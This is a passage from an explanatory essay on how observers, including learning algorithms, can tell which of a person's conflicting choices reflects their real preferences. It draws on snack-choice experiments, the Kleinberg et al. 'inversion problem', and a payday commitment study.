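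Matching the two states doesn't remove every conflict either. When Read and van Leeuwen returned with the snacks a week later, they let everyone choose again. Among people who had just had lunch on both occasions, the share choosing junk food rose from 26% to about 70%. Across all four groups, about 70 of the 99 people who had planned to eat fruit changed their minds, compared with about 5 of the 101 who had planned to eat junk food. People wanted different things for next week than for now. Hunger can't explain the change among those who were equally full both times, and random error wouldn't turn a clear majority for fruit into a clear majority against it.

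### What people endorse on reflection

The best reason to favor one of a person's conflicting wishes is that the person regards the other as a temptation, as people often do. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary "smart" pantry that learns what its owner eats and restocks itself. The owner can't resist Doritos, so she keeps only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects how quickly she finishes them and starts ordering large ones. It predicts her eating very well and always reorders milk, but she now eats many more Doritos than she wants to and has mixed feelings about owning it.

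Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously. They call working back from behaviour to a state of mind an inversion problem, and argue that more data on behaviour can't solve it without a psychological theory of how states of mind lead to behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans make a similar point about a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks him. They note that an IRL algorithm can't learn from the data whether the blow reflects his values, because it never observes the mental processes that connect the two.

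The pantry example also shows that discounting some choices need not be paternalistic. The owner made the small-bag rule herself, so a pantry that followed it would be carrying out her decision.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing more automatic behaviour with less automatic behaviour. Clicking on an article takes little thought, whereas reading it to the end or commenting on it takes more. A company could also survey a small sample of users about what they want to see, learn how their answers relate to their clicks, and apply the result to everyone else. In a Facebook study that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, the news feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even though users said they valued those posts equally. The site's friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately, showed no such pattern. This fits the idea that the feed had learned from clicks made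 with little thought, though users may also have told the researchers what sounded fair.

Even the most deliberate behaviour in the company's data is still partly automatic. To estimate what people would choose with full deliberation, the company needs a mathematical model that extrapolates beyond those data, and Kleinberg and colleagues say that psychology has few such models.

Their other main example is a tired expert. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift, yet Kleinberg and colleagues know of no algorithm trained on medical judgements that allows for fatigue. Most such algorithms don't record how long the doctor had been working. The case for following the rested judgement is very strong here because an X-ray either shows a tumour or doesn't, whereas Nadia's choice of dinner has no right answer. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that we can never measure true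 preferences, and that practised, automatic responses are sometimes better than deliberate ones.

People also have to reflect in some state. Nadia reflects at six o'clock, sober and not yet hungry, and Omar's refusal of the anaesthetic was deliberate. We could ask Nadia which of her two orders should count, but Bernheim and Rangel point out that she would have to answer in advance and from a distance. Her answer therefore can't neutrally settle whether choices made from a distance deserve priority. If we asked her which answer to *that* question should count, the same problem would arise, and so on without end.

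Asking Nadia the next morning is no better. Read and van Leeuwen note that people reconstruct their past desires partly from their present ones, so when she has heartburn, her account of how much she enjoyed the kebab is unreliable.

### Does commitment show what someone really wants?

A commitment seems to be stronger evidence than an opinion because the person gives something up to make it. Ravi gave up the convenience of his car because he expected to choose badly after the party. But not every commitment rests on a better forecast. Read and van Leeuwen discuss Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He knew what he would want when he heard them, and he wanted to prevent himself from getting it. His commitment shows which wish he favoured beforehand, which we already knew.

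Willingness to commit can also depend on the person's state. Dykstra (2024), in *Patience Across Payday*, recruited 1,229 people in the United States who received a monthly salary and did small online jobs on the side. Each had a 1% chance of winning $50 and chose whether to receive it on a future payday or about three weeks later, when money often runs short. Choosing the later date committed them to not spending the $50 early. Dykstra randomly assigned people to decide two, five, eight or eleven days before payday, or one day after it.

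One day after payday, 34.5% chose to commit. Eight days before payday, the figure was 11.8 percentage points higher, though the size of this difference is quite uncertain (the rough 95% interval is 3 to 21 points). Among people with only one main source of income besides the online jobs, the difference was 16.2 points. People were also most likely to say they were low on cash eight days before payday (68%, compared with 57% just after payday). In the full sample, the commitment rate on the other three days did not differ reliably from the rate on the day after payday.

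Both possible payment dates were at least a month away, so the impatience for immediate money that Carvalho and colleagues found before payday can't explain the result. Carelessness probably doesn't explain it either. Random choices would pull the figure towards 50%, but about three-quarters of the people deciding eight days before payday would have had to pick at random to produce the whole increase. Only 2.5% of all respondents said they had chosen at random or that the timing didn't matter.

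Dykstra's explanation is that being short of money helps people foresee being short of money. If so, people are misinformed when they are comfortable, as Omar was, and the commitments they make before payday deserve more weight. But people would make the same choices if being short of money instead led them to overestimate how short they would be next month, just as Read and van Leeuwen's hungry participants chose too much junk food for a time when they would be full.

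The reasons people gave don't show whether those who committed or those who declined had forecast better. Of those who committed and explained why, 93% said that the later date would help them. Those who declined often mentioned regular bills or a budget, or simply preferred to have the money sooner. To find out who was right, researchers would have to follow people into the later month and record who ran out of money.

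Until then, an observer should treat a commitment as one more choice made in a particular state. This also matters for paternalism, where enforcing a commitment seems more respectful than imposing a rule because the person asked for it. Dykstra suggests that policymakers could use moments of scarcity to encourage decisions that favour the future. But if people's choices depend on the day they are asked, whoever picks the day has some influence over what they choose, and a seller of expensive loans could use the same technique.

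It would be fairer to offer each person the commitment twice, once when money is short and once when it isn't. Accepting both times is much better evidence of a settled wish than accepting only once. Dykstra asked each participant on only one day, so we can't tell from the experiment how many would have accepted both times.
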